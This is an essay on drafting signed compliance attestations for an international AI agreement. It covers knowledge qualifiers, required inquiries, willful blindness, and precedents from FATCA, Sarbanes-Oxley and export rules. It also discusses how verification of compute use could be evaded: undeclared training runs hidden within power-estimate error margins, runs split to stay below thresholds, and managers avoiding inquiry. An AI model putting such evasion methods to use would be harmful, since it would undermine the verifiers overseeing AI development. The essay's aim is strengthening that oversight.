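# Drafting personal attestations for an international AI agreement so that signers cannot rely on ignorance

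## What a personal attestation is and how a knowledge qualifier weakens it

A personal attestation is a statement about compliance that a named individual signs and has to answer for. Regulators collect such statements from company officers in finance, tax, export control and other fields. In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), a senior person at an AI developer would sign the statement and send it to a verifier, the body or state entitled to check compliance. No AI treaty in force contains such a clause, so a drafter must borrow wording from elsewhere.

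Signers seldom want to vouch for everything that happens in a large company, so they ask for a knowledge qualifier, such as "to the best of my knowledge", which limits the statement to what the signer knows. This is a reasonable request from an honest person, but the qualifier also lets a signer who never asked any questions sign truthfully while colleagues break the rules.

### Why states would verify an AI agreement

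*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fear that a state may end up at a strategic disadvantage if it limits its AI development while a rival secretly continues. A state may therefore limit its development only if it can check that the rival is doing the same.

Checking begins with declarations, in which a state or developer reports its AI chips, its training runs (the computations that produce or alter a model) and other covered activity. A developer may lie about how it made a model, or may describe a forbidden run honestly and hope that nobody notices. In both cases, the verifier can examine the code, data and finished model, and rerun part of the computation to see whether the results match.

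Undeclared activity offers no such starting point. The verifier has to establish that no activity is missing from the declarations, whether on computing clusters it knows about or in data centers it doesn't. One technical approach is to estimate from power use how much computing a cluster did and compare that with the declared total. But Baker and colleagues note that a chip may run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the job, so the estimates have wide margins of error and a small enough run can go undetected within them. They also observe that a sensible violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. A signed statement is therefore most useful where technical verification is weakest, which for now is probably in detecting undeclared runs.

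### People as a source of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to be able to catch a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. All three still have unsolved engineering problems. The other three rely on how hard it is for a large group of people to keep a secret, and states could set them up much sooner.

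In a whistleblower program, employees choose to come forward. The developer would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured, so that observers could not tell informants from colleagues on routine visits. Rewards and anonymity might encourage people to talk, and employees could check some of their employer's declarations in private. Interviews work even on people who have not chosen to reveal anything. The verifier questions staff within an agreed scope, which protects trade secrets, and looks for inconsistent answers. National intelligence agencies can work without the developer's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

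Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reliable any of this would be. A violator could confine the work to a small, vetted and closely watched group, with fewer potential informants than the 287 contributors OpenAI publicly credits for GPT-4 or the 1,254 Google DeepMind credits for Gemini. Automation also shrinks the number of people involved, though Baker and colleagues think that leaders, data-center staff and human overseers may remain. That favors attestations somewhat, because the people senior enough to sign would be among the last to be replaced, even if fewer colleagues were left to contradict them.

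None of the six layers is a personal attestation, and the declaration duties in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, do not include one either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability. It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Under Article IV, states would ban most runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP started, they would report it and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of its size. Under Article V, they would keep a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and update it at least every 90 days. Operators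 would also declare what their chips are doing, and the coalition's technical body could arrange to rerun declared jobs as a check.

These articles provide for detecting false declarations by rerunning jobs, inspecting sites, interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. The duties in Articles I to IX fall on states and operators, and no individual at a developer has to attest that a declaration is accurate. Inspectors must approve the larger permitted runs in writing, but they work for the American and Chinese governments. Article IX provides for penalties on researchers and organizations for doing restricted research, but not for wrongly attesting that nobody did.

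One clause has much the same weakness as a knowledge qualifier. It requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it. Read on its own, the clause gives a state that never looks nothing to report, although that state would still breach its separate duty to prevent such runs.

### What a signature could add

A personal attestation could oblige its signer to find out whether the statement is true. Whistleblowers and interviewees have no such duty, since whistleblowers act on what they happen to have seen and interviewees answer the questions they are asked. If the agreement sets required inquiries, which are steps the signer must take before signing, then someone with the authority to demand answers inside the company has to demand them.

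A personal attestation would also give the verifier someone to hold responsible. Baker and colleagues list attribution among the problems facing any verification scheme. When a violation is discovered, it may be hard to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, or whether a government backed the company. They suggest reporting duties, so that silence from a party that should have noticed becomes a sign of complicity. The same reasoning applies to an individual who signs a personal attestation. This does little against a government that orders the violation and protects the signer, but it may do more against a company that violates the agreement on its own.

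A knowledge qualifier also makes it harder for other employees to recognize a false attestation. "We comply with the agreement" is already too vague for an engineer to contradict. But if the attestation says "No undeclared training run above 10^22 FLOP took place on our clusters between July 1 and September 30", an engineer who launched such a run in August can see at once that it is false. If the signer adds "to the best of my knowledge", the engineer can no longer tell, because the statement is now about what the signer knew, and someone several levels down has no idea what that was.

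The attestation also reveals almost nothing confidential, because it is one sentence about what did not happen. Full declarations would contain a developer's most valuable secrets, including the model itself, and Baker and colleagues devote much of their work to letting a verifier test those declarations without leaking the secrets.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an accord with President Donald Trump. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior,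 an internal team makes sure that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

The accord's steps are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described it to reporters as a "statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

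The executives signed personally, but they did not make an attestation, because they promised what their companies would do in future and did not state that any company had done anything. Nobody can check a promise of "robust internal controls" against last quarter's records and find it false. The text also places responsibility for safe development on "every company" and does not mention the person signing for it. Some outside critics objected to the vague language. One of them, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability and regulation.

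The second layer could still be the basis for an attestation. The head of the internal team might attest that the team tested a specific list of controls between two dates and found a specific list of failures. An auditor could check that claim about the past.

### A compute chief and sixty team leads

Suppose a developer's compute chief, the executive in charge of its chips, sends the verifier a signed statement every quarter: "To the best of my knowledge, no undeclared training run at this company exceeded the agreed threshold in the past quarter." Sixty team leads can start jobs on the chips. Three layers of management separate them from the compute chief, who has never met most of them.

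What the compute chief would notice unprompted depends a good deal on the threshold. Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips running for months, which an executive in charge of chips could hardly miss. A run of 10^22 FLOP would be easier to miss. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach that total in about a week; at the same efficiency, a thousand would need less than three hours. Even 10^24 FLOP would take ten thousand H100s little more than a day. A single team at a large developer could cross either threshold over a weekend.

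Suppose one team carries out a run without declaring it. The easiest way for the compute chief to stay truthful is never to ask about such runs. When the form arrives, nobody has reported a problem, so the compute chief signs it. The statement is true because it covers only what the compute chief knows about undeclared runs, which is nothing.

Alternatively, the compute chief may hear about a run only in conversation. A director remarks after a meeting that one of the teams had a big job running over the weekend and that the paperwork will follow. If the compute chief takes this to mean that an undeclared run probably happened and deliberately avoids confirming it, that is willful blindness. A knowledge standard broader than actual knowledge could cover this, but proving it is harder because, a year later, the only evidence is two people's memories of one remark.

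Many hints will not get even that far. A team lead's worry has to pass through four conversations to reach the compute chief. If each person in the chain speaks up 70% of the time, the worry reaches the chief only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), even if nobody is hiding anything.

A more careful compute chief asks the senior managers for signed statements of their own, which makes them sub-certifiers, people whose signed word the signer relies on. Each layer of managers asks the layer below for the same thing, and everybody writes "to the best of my knowledge". If the managers at the bottom never ask the 60 team leads, the compute chief collects truthful statements even though nobody has asked the person who launched the run. This may be the worst case for a verifier, because the process looks diligent from outside.

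### How much the verifier learns from a signature

To illustrate the weakness with invented numbers, suppose that before receiving the form, the verifier puts the odds that the developer is complying at 9 to 1 (a 90% probability). If the form is signed, the verifier multiplies those odds by the chance that a signer at a compliant developer would sign, divided by the chance that a signer at a violating developer would.

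Nearly everybody signs under the compute chief's wording. Suppose 98% sign at compliant developers and 90% sign at violating ones, where most signers don't know anything is wrong. The new odds are 9 × 0.98 / 0.90, or 9.8 to 1, which raises the verifier's confidence from 90% to 90.7%.

Now suppose the agreement requires the compute chief to make specified inquiries first, and that 90% of signers at compliant developers and 30% of those at violating ones still sign. The calculation becomes 9 × 0.90 / 0.30, or 27 to 1, which is about 96.4%. Spread over 1,000 developers, 900 of them compliant, the two cases look like this:

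| | Knowledge qualifier, no inquiries | Required inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and signs | 882 | 810 |
| Compliant and refuses | 18 | 90 |
| Violating and signs | 90 | 30 |
| Violating and refuses | 10 | 70 |
| Odds of compliance, given a signature | 9.8 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

The fall from 90 to 30 could happen in more than one way. Perhaps, without inquiries, 80 of the 100 signers at violating developers don't know about the violation and sign truthfully, 10 know and lie, and 10 know and refuse. With inquiries, only 20 remain ignorant, 10 lie and 70 refuse. The whole gain then comes from reducing ignorance, but this breakdown assumes that people who find out about a violation mostly refuse to sign. If half of the 80 who now know lied, as half did without inquiries, 60 would sign and the odds would reach only 13.5 to 1. Inquiries can make a signer find out about a violation, but whether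 the signer then refuses or lies depends largely on the consequences of lying.

Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Applying that presumption to refused attestations would often be unfair, because with required inquiries, 90 of the 160 refusals in the table come from developers that kept the rules.

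## Wording the statement and the knowledge standard

The compute chief's quarterly statement can take at least five forms, which differ in how they treat a signer who never asked. Suppose one team carried out an undeclared run during the quarter. The table compares three compute chiefs: one who heard nothing and asked nobody, one who heard the director's remark about a big weekend job and avoided following up, and one who asked all 60 team leads and was lied to by the one responsible.

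| Wording | Never asked | Suspected and avoided asking | Asked, but a team lead lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know of no undeclared run" | True | True, unless the law counts willful blindness as knowledge | True |
| "To the best of my knowledge and belief, there was no undeclared run" | True | False if the suspicion amounts to belief | True |
| "Having made reasonable inquiries, I know of no undeclared run" | False | False | True |
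| "I know of no undeclared run", under an agreement that deems the chief to know whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed | False if asking would have exposed the run | False if asking would have exposed the run | True, unless other sources would have exposed the run |
| "There was no undeclared run" | False | False | False |

### Knowledge, belief and inquiry

Actual knowledge is the easiest standard to sign under and the hardest to enforce. Simons explains in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that, in criminal law, a person knows a fact only if they believe it and it is true. It is unclear how confident the person has to be. Forgetting also helps the signer. If the compute chief read about an August run but had honestly forgotten it by October, a court would presumably find that the chief did not know about it.

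Adding "and belief" covers a compute chief who has seen no proof of an undeclared run but is convinced that one happened. It doesn't cover moderate suspicion, because somebody who puts the chance of an undeclared run at 40% can still sincerely believe that there was none. Most hints in a large company will raise suspicions of about that strength or weaker.

The words "having made reasonable inquiries" add a claim about the signer's own conduct. If the compute chief asked nobody, the statement is false even if every team followed the rules, and the verifier can show this from emails and calendars without proving what the chief was thinking. But "reasonable" is open to interpretation. One compute chief might think it means messaging three directors, while another might think it means talking to each of the 60 team leads, so the agreement should list the inquiries it requires.

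### Deemed knowledge in export and investment rules

Some rules keep the word "know" but define it broadly. American exporters need a license for certain shipments if they know the goods are going to a forbidden user or use. The export rules define knowledge to include both "positive knowledge" of a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts".

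Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, trace the same standard to a 1988 provision of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. The export rules adopted the standard in 1996. In one bribery case they describe, the evidence of awareness was entirely circumstantial. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatizations there were especially prone to it. He had also seen press reports accusing his business partner of corruption and had put shell companies between himself and the partner.

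The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export rules, tells companies, "Do not self-blind." For instance, an exporter should not tell its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning what they want the product for. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect a company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. The equivalent for the compute chief would be telling team leads to leave job sizes out of their weekly reports.

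The same guidance has a gap that an AI agreement should not copy. Unless a "red flag" appears or a rule expressly requires an inquiry, an exporter need not ask anything and may rely on what the customer says. A compute chief who has heard nothing would be safe under that rule. The rule makes some sense for exporters, who cannot look inside a customer's business, but a compute chief can check the company's own job logs.

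"High probability" has also proved hard to define. In its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing it with "more likely than not" and asking what a reasonable person would have concluded. BIS presented this as a clarification that would change little in practice, but the most frequent complaint in the 18 comments it received was that the change was substantive. BIS withdrew the proposal in the Federal Register (2006).

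The 2004 proposal would also have excluded from its new definition of "knowledge" requirements to certify that a statement is true to the best of the signer's knowledge. A broad definition elsewhere in an agreement may therefore not apply to the attestation. If the agreement is meant to deem the signer to know certain things, the attestation clause should make that explicit.

The Treasury Department's rules on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, including AI, go further than the export rules. Their *Knowledge* (2024) section in the Code of Federal Regulations covers actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and mere "reason to know". Under the *Scope* section and those that follow it, an investor who fails to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" may be found to have had reason to know. The department's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024) say that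 such an investor may be responsible for whatever the inquiry would have turned up.

This approach removes the reward for not asking, but the verifier then has to prove what would have happened if the compute chief had asked. If the team lead would have lied, asking might have revealed nothing. The approach is also hard on an honest signer, who cannot tell from the statement alone whether it is true.

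A regulator can also give signers the relevant knowledge directly. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes 2025 guidance in which BIS told companies that certain Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, had probably been developed in violation of the export rules. The verifier of an AI agreement could similarly notify signers of a suspicious cluster or contractor. Anyone who received the notice could no longer claim ignorance of its contents, and nobody would have to work out what an inquiry would have revealed.

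### How company sale contracts define knowledge

Lawyers who draft contracts for the sale of companies have long dealt with the same problem. The seller makes statements about the business, for example that nobody is threatening to sue it, and limits some of them to "the seller's knowledge". The contract usually names the people whose knowledge counts as the seller's, such as the chief executive, the finance chief and the general counsel. It may cover only what those people actually know, or also what they would reasonably be expected to learn by inquiring, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

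Constructive knowledge is now the norm in agreements to buy private companies. It appeared in 90% of the deals in the American Bar Association's latest survey, according to the law firm Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study* (2026). The survey covered 139 purchase agreements from 2024 and early 2025. Prices ranged from $25 million to $900 million and were mostly below $200 million, according to Pearlman and Paterno's *Announcing the ABA's 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study*. SRS Acquiom (2025), which provides services for such deals, found constructive knowledge in 93% to 96% of its own deals in each of the three most recent years and actual knowledge in 4% to 6%.

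These figures show that businesspeople accept assumed inquiries when a mistake costs money, but they are weaker evidence of what people would accept when they face personal punishment. In a sale contract, the knowledge definition mostly determines whether the buyer or the seller bears a loss, and 63% of the agreements in the Bar Association's survey mentioned insurance against inaccurate statements. A compute chief who could be fined or imprisoned for the same mistake would bargain harder.

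The list of named people is worth borrowing in any case. An agreement could count the combined knowledge of the compute chief, the directors above the team leads and the engineer who runs the job scheduler. Keeping the compute chief uninformed would then not help a violator if the engineer had seen the run. But a violator could see from a fixed list whom to keep uninformed, so it would be better to define the group by ability, for example as everyone who can approve or start a run above the threshold.

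### Certifying accounts and foreign investments

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They make two of the certified statements "based on the officer's knowledge". One is that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and the other is that the financial statements "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition.

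The rest of the certification has no knowledge qualifier. The officers state that they have reviewed the report, that they are responsible for internal controls, and that they evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. They also state that they designed the controls so that material information "is made known to such officers by others within those entities". Finally, they state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud involving managers or employees with a significant role in them.

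An officer who signs may not know that a number is false, but has personally vouched for a system meant to reveal it. The compute chief's version might read: "Based on my knowledge, no undeclared run took place. I have set up controls designed to bring every run above 10^22 FLOP to my attention, and I evaluated them within the past 90 days." A compute chief who had never asked about runs could not honestly sign the second sentence. But if the controls existed and missed a run, both sentences could still be true.

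Section 906 of the same act, by contrast, requires officers to certify without a knowledge qualifier that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's condition. The knowledge test appears only in the penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was willful.

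The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for national-security risks, also requires unqualified statements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification* rule for real estate deals requires the chief executive or an authorized designee to certify that a filing "fully complies" with the committee's requirements and "is accurate and complete in all material respects". The certification covers the deal and the signer's own side, including parents and subsidiaries, but not the other party. A false certification is punishable under the federal false-statements law only if the signer lied knowingly and willfully.

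The CFIUS rule shows that governments can get unqualified statements from senior people. But a CFIUS filing describes a single deal, which an executive can review with lawyers in a few days. The compute chief would be vouching for thousands of jobs started by 60 teams over three months.

### Should the knowledge test be in the statement or in the penalty?

The Section 906 and CFIUS certifications suggest a way to resolve the conflict between an honest signer and a suspicious verifier. The signer makes a plain statement of fact, such as "No undeclared run took place," and the agreement separately specifies what the signer must have known or done before anybody can punish them. If there was an undeclared run, the statement is wrong whatever the signer knew, and the verifier can demand a correction and start an investigation. Punishing the compute chief would also require knowledge, recklessness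 or a skipped inquiry.

In the invented figures used earlier, 90 of the 100 signers at violating developers signed the qualified statement, and 80 of those did so truthfully because they knew nothing. Without the qualifier, all 90 statements would be false. A verifier who found a run would only have to show that it took place to prove the statement false, and could wait to examine what the signer knew.

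The difference also matters for corrections. Suppose a job log found in November reveals a run from August. The compute chief's October statement "to the best of my knowledge" was true when made and remains true, so there is nothing to correct. The Treasury's investment rules require anyone who has made a certification to notify the department promptly on learning of a material inaccuracy in it. An AI agreement could copy that duty, but it would do little unless the original statement was about the run itself rather than the signer's knowledge of it.

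The main objection is that signers must assert something nobody in their position can be sure of. A careful head of compute may refuse on principle, or fear that an employer, newspaper or foreign court will call a wrong statement a lie, regardless of the agreement's terms. Banks raised similar worries about New York's Part 504 rule on transaction monitoring. The agreement can reduce the problem by calling a wrong statement "incorrect" instead of "false", guaranteeing that a diligent signer commits no offense, and letting signers list what they could not establish.

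The statement could also be split between the developer and the compute chief. The developer would declare that no undeclared run took place, and the compute chief would attest only that they had made the inquiries and had no unresolved doubts. More people would probably sign this narrower attestation, and the verifier would still have a plain statement to act on. But if the developer's declaration turned out to be wrong, no named person would have to correct it. It seems better for the compute chief to sign both parts, provided that the protection for honest mistakes is explicit.

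### Simons's objections to willful blindness

If punishment depends on knowledge, courts need a way to deal with people who avoided learning the facts on purpose. American federal courts use the willful blindness doctrine, which treats such people as if they had known. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the doctrine applies only if the person believed there was a "high probability" that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

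Simons supports the willful blindness doctrine in principle, because somebody who takes a risk and avoids the truth for a bad reason may be about as blameworthy as somebody who knows it. But after researching hundreds of recent cases, he concludes that courts should narrow the doctrine considerably or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it fairly.

He objects to the suspicion requirement because courts almost never define "high probability", so a juror might think of 20%, 40% or near certainty. He also objects that many courts excuse a defendant who actually believed that the fact did not exist, which is hard to reconcile with believing it highly probable. A compute chief who admired the team leads could claim that excuse, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

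The avoidance is even harder to prove. *Global-Tech* seems to require active steps, such as telling a colleague not to look into something. The federal appeals court in Chicago has accepted a purely mental decision not to ask as enough, but admitted that judges generally cannot tell such a decision from a lack of curiosity. Some decisions not to ask are also not culpable. For example, a driver who begins to suspect there are drugs in the car may have no safe place to stop and check.

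Simons also doubts that jurors can tell the mental states apart. In experiments he cites, ordinary people reliably distinguished purposeful from knowing conduct and reckless from negligent conduct, but not knowing from reckless conduct, the two categories that willful blindness is supposed to fall between.

A specified duty to ask avoids several of these problems. If the agreement requires the compute chief to put a written question to every team lead, the verifier can establish whether the chief did so without estimating how suspicious the chief was or why nobody asked. The agreement can list good reasons for not asking as exceptions. Simons also notes, but does not pursue, the question of whether courts may stretch the word "knowledge" in a statute to cover people who did not know. If the agreement makes failure to ask a separate breach, nobody has to stretch the word to cover a chief who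 didn't ask.

The idea also has academic support. Simons reports that the philosopher Alexander Sarch would require proof that a willfully blind defendant had breached a duty to inform himself before acting. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender would expect such people to take reasonable steps to learn the facts, but would punish them less than people who knew. That seems right for the compute chief, since forgetting to write to three team leads is much less serious than concealing a run. Requiring an inquiry also doesn't cover a compute chief who asks every question and then ignores a worrying answer, so the agreement still needs a recklessness test for that case.

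### Truthfulness duties in the state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that prohibit some false statements. California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misstating how far they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

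In effect, California has moved the knowledge test from the statement to an exception. A developer's claim can be false whatever its managers knew, and their state of mind matters only to the exception. That exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, which is useful against deliberate ignorance. A company that never checked might have spoken in good faith, but would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

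METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as similar to the California law, with some additions. Both take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, and they could face a penalty of $1,000 a day for submitting false information.

These duties bind companies, and the penalties are small relative to their revenue. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and its stricter rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost such a company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The closest thing to a personal attestation is the lead auditor's signature on the yearly outside audit report that Illinois requires starting in 2028. The lead auditor works for the audit firm and has no control over the developer's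 chips.

### Whether the wording makes people more honest

Besides having legal effects, the wording might make people less willing to lie. Zickfeld, Ścigała, Elbæk and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, tested this with 21,506 online participants in Britain and the United States. They played a tax game in which under-reporting their income earned them real money. Some participants first took one of 21 honesty oaths that researchers in the field had proposed and selected, and others took none.

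Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, so a drafter should test an attestation's wording on people instead of relying on a committee's judgment of what sounds solemn.

The players knew their own incomes, but most of the signers in the earlier example did not know about the violation. An oath helps much more when signers have had to find out the truth. Suppose, very optimistically, that an oath halved lying among executives too. Without required inquiries, 10 of the 100 signers at violating developers know and lie. Cutting that to 5 raises the odds of compliance, given a signature, only from 9.8 to 1 to about 10.4 to 1. In the pessimistic case with inquiries, where 40 signers find out and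 lie, cutting that to 20 raises the odds from 13.5 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

The position of the signature seems to make no difference, although Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and a field experiment at a car insurer, where customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles. Government agencies adopted the idea.

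In 2020, the original authors and two colleagues published *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, which reported no effect in five looser replications with 4,559 participants or in a preregistered direct replication with 1,235. The following year, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper. Customers in the data were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 20,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the paper that September.

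### Draft wording for the compute chief

The compute chief's statement could read as follows, with the bracketed details filled in each quarter:

> From [July 1] to [September 30], no training run above 10^22 FLOP took place on computing that [the developer] owned or rented, except for runs declared to the verifier and any listed below.
>
> Before signing, I made every inquiry that the agreement requires, except for any listed below. I have also listed every question that went unanswered and every sign of an undeclared run that I could not explain.

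The agreement itself would contain the consequences:

> If the first sentence of the statement is incorrect, the signer must correct it within five days of finding out, and the verifier may investigate. Both rules apply whatever the signer knew when signing. A signer commits an offense by signing (a) while knowing that the statement is incorrect, (b) after noticing a specific sign of an undeclared run and neither explaining nor listing it, or (c) after skipping a required inquiry without listing it. The maximum penalty is highest for (a) and lowest for (c). A signer who has done none of these things commits no offense, even if the statement is incorrect. Signers count as knowing the contents of any notice that the verifier delivered to them before they signed.

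Paragraph 2(b) replaces "high probability" with a standard closer to the red flags used in export controls. The director's remark about a big weekend job with the paperwork still to come would meet that standard, and the compute chief would have to look into it or list it. Proving that the conversation took place might still depend on two people's memories. Paragraph 2(c) is easier to enforce, because the compute chief had to ask the team leads about undeclared runs whether or not the director made that remark.

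## Inquiries the signer must make before signing

The draft statement has the compute chief attest to making "every inquiry that the agreement requires", so the agreement has to list those inquiries. If it required only a "reasonable inquiry", a chief who had emailed three directors would argue that this was reasonable because executives at other developers do the same, and courts in two countries could easily disagree about whether it was enough.

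Hindsight makes the dispute worse. Once an undeclared run comes to light, everybody knows which team lead the chief should have asked, and not asking that person looks careless, even though on September 30 it could have been any of 60 team leads. An honest signer needs to know before signing how many inquiries are enough.

### How FATCA defines a reasonable inquiry

American tax rules contain an unusually specific definition. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010 to find Americans' undeclared accounts abroad. Participating foreign banks agree to report Americans' accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They must also withhold 30% of certain payments to banks outside the system, which gives those banks a strong reason to join. Each participating bank appoints a "responsible officer", who oversees compliance and certifies it to the IRS.

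The officer who signs should be someone who can find out whether the attestation is true. In the Federal Register (2019), the Treasury and the IRS acknowledged that, at firms handling FATCA duties for investment funds, the person best placed to know about compliance might not be one of the firm's own officers, so they widened the definition of "responsible officer." For the same reason, an AI agreement might name the compute chief as signer rather than the chief executive, who is further from the team leads.

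One FATCA certification is close to what the compute chief would sign. The officer certifies, "to the best of my knowledge after conducting a reasonable inquiry", that the bank had no formal or informal practices for helping customers avoid FATCA. The certification covers August 6, 2011, until two years after the bank's agreement took effect. Like a compute chief attesting that there were no undeclared runs, the officer vouches that something did not happen, and the subordinates who would know may have reason to hide it.

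Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *FFI agreement* (2021), a reasonable inquiry requires the officer to review the bank's procedures and send a written inquiry, such as an email to the relevant business lines. The written inquiry must require the staff who sign up and manage customers to say whether they themselves engaged in such practices. This is much better than asking managers whether they have heard of a problem.

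The regulation also gives examples of the practices. Staff might suggest that customers split an account to keep it below the high-value threshold, or close it to avoid reporting. They might remove signs of an American connection from the file, help manipulate balances, or deliberately fail to disclose an account they know is American. An employee who would not admit to "assisting avoidance" might remember telling a customer to split an account. An AI team could similarly split one run above 10^22 FLOP into two that each stay below it.

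However, the definition sets no exact question, no deadline for replies, and no instructions for handling missing or strange replies. The IRS also learns almost nothing about how the officer asked. On its *Certification of Compliance with the Due Diligence Requirements for Pre-existing Accounts*, an officer who answers "yes" to the statement about avoidance practices can submit the form without answering further questions. An officer who questioned 400 employees would file the same answer as one who questioned four. An AI agreement should at least require the signer to report how many people they asked and how many answered.

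### FATCA's periodic certification

The responsible officer also certifies the bank's compliance every three years. Before certifying, the officer or a designee must review the compliance program and the bank's actual compliance, and the officer must consider the results. If the bank has no uncorrected material failures or defaults, the officer certifies that its internal controls are effective. Otherwise, the officer makes a "qualified certification", which admits the problem and commits the bank to fixing it. Neither version contains a knowledge qualifier.

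According to the IRS's *RO certification* guidance, a material failure is a breach that an employee caused deliberately or that resulted from inadequate controls. On its *Periodic Certification* form, the officer answers yes or no for each of seven kinds of failure, including failures to report accounts, withhold tax or deposit the tax withheld. If the answer is yes, the officer must describe the failure, say roughly when it happened and explain what the bank did about it. If the bank has not finished correcting the failure, the officer gives a plan with an estimated date.

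Some of these questions are easier to evade than others. The officer has to say whether the bank "deliberately or systematically" failed to report accounts, so an officer who finds 40 unreported accounts might call them isolated mistakes and answer "no". It is harder to evade the question of whether the bank has set aside money for a possible FATCA tax bill, because the answer is in the bank's books. A bank that has set money aside also already thinks it may have a problem. The compute chief's questions should be like this second one. A team lead should have to report every run above the threshold without first deciding whether anybody broke the rules deliberately.

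The IRS grants no waivers from certification. An officer who sends nothing, or who selects "unable to complete", puts the bank in default. The regulation gives the bank 45 days to fix a default, although current IRS guidance describes 60. If the bank ignores two notices, the IRS sends a termination notice, and the bank has 90 days to act before it loses its registration. The IRS does not list a qualified certification among the results for which it will issue a default notice. A bank therefore does better to admit a failure and promise to correct it than to stay silent, and an AI agreement should create the same incentive.

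FATCA's timetable is much too slow to copy, because people would forget a weekend training run before the signer had to ask about it. According to an IRS bulletin, officers had to certify the period ending December 31, 2025, by July 1, 2026. The certification covering a failure in January 2023 could therefore have come three and a half years later.

A duty to inquire also needs its own penalty. TaxConnections' *What could be the consequences to a Responsible Officer*, written while the FATCA rules were still proposals, expected officers to certify under penalty of perjury. But prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, and even gross negligence would not be enough. An officer who asked too few people out of laziness would probably escape conviction. Under the draft, the compute chief could be punished for the same conduct, because skipping a required inquiry is itself an offense.

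### Pollution permits and British company audits

American companies with permits to discharge wastewater certify their reports under 40 CFR 122.22(d), a federal environmental rule. The signer may be a senior corporate officer, a plant manager with enough authority, or a delegate with overall responsibility for the facility or for environmental matters. Under the wording in the eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, the signer first states that they directed or supervised preparing the report, under a system designed to make qualified people gather the information properly. They then certify that the information is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief, "based on my inquiry of the person or persons who manage the system" or of those directly responsible for gathering the information.

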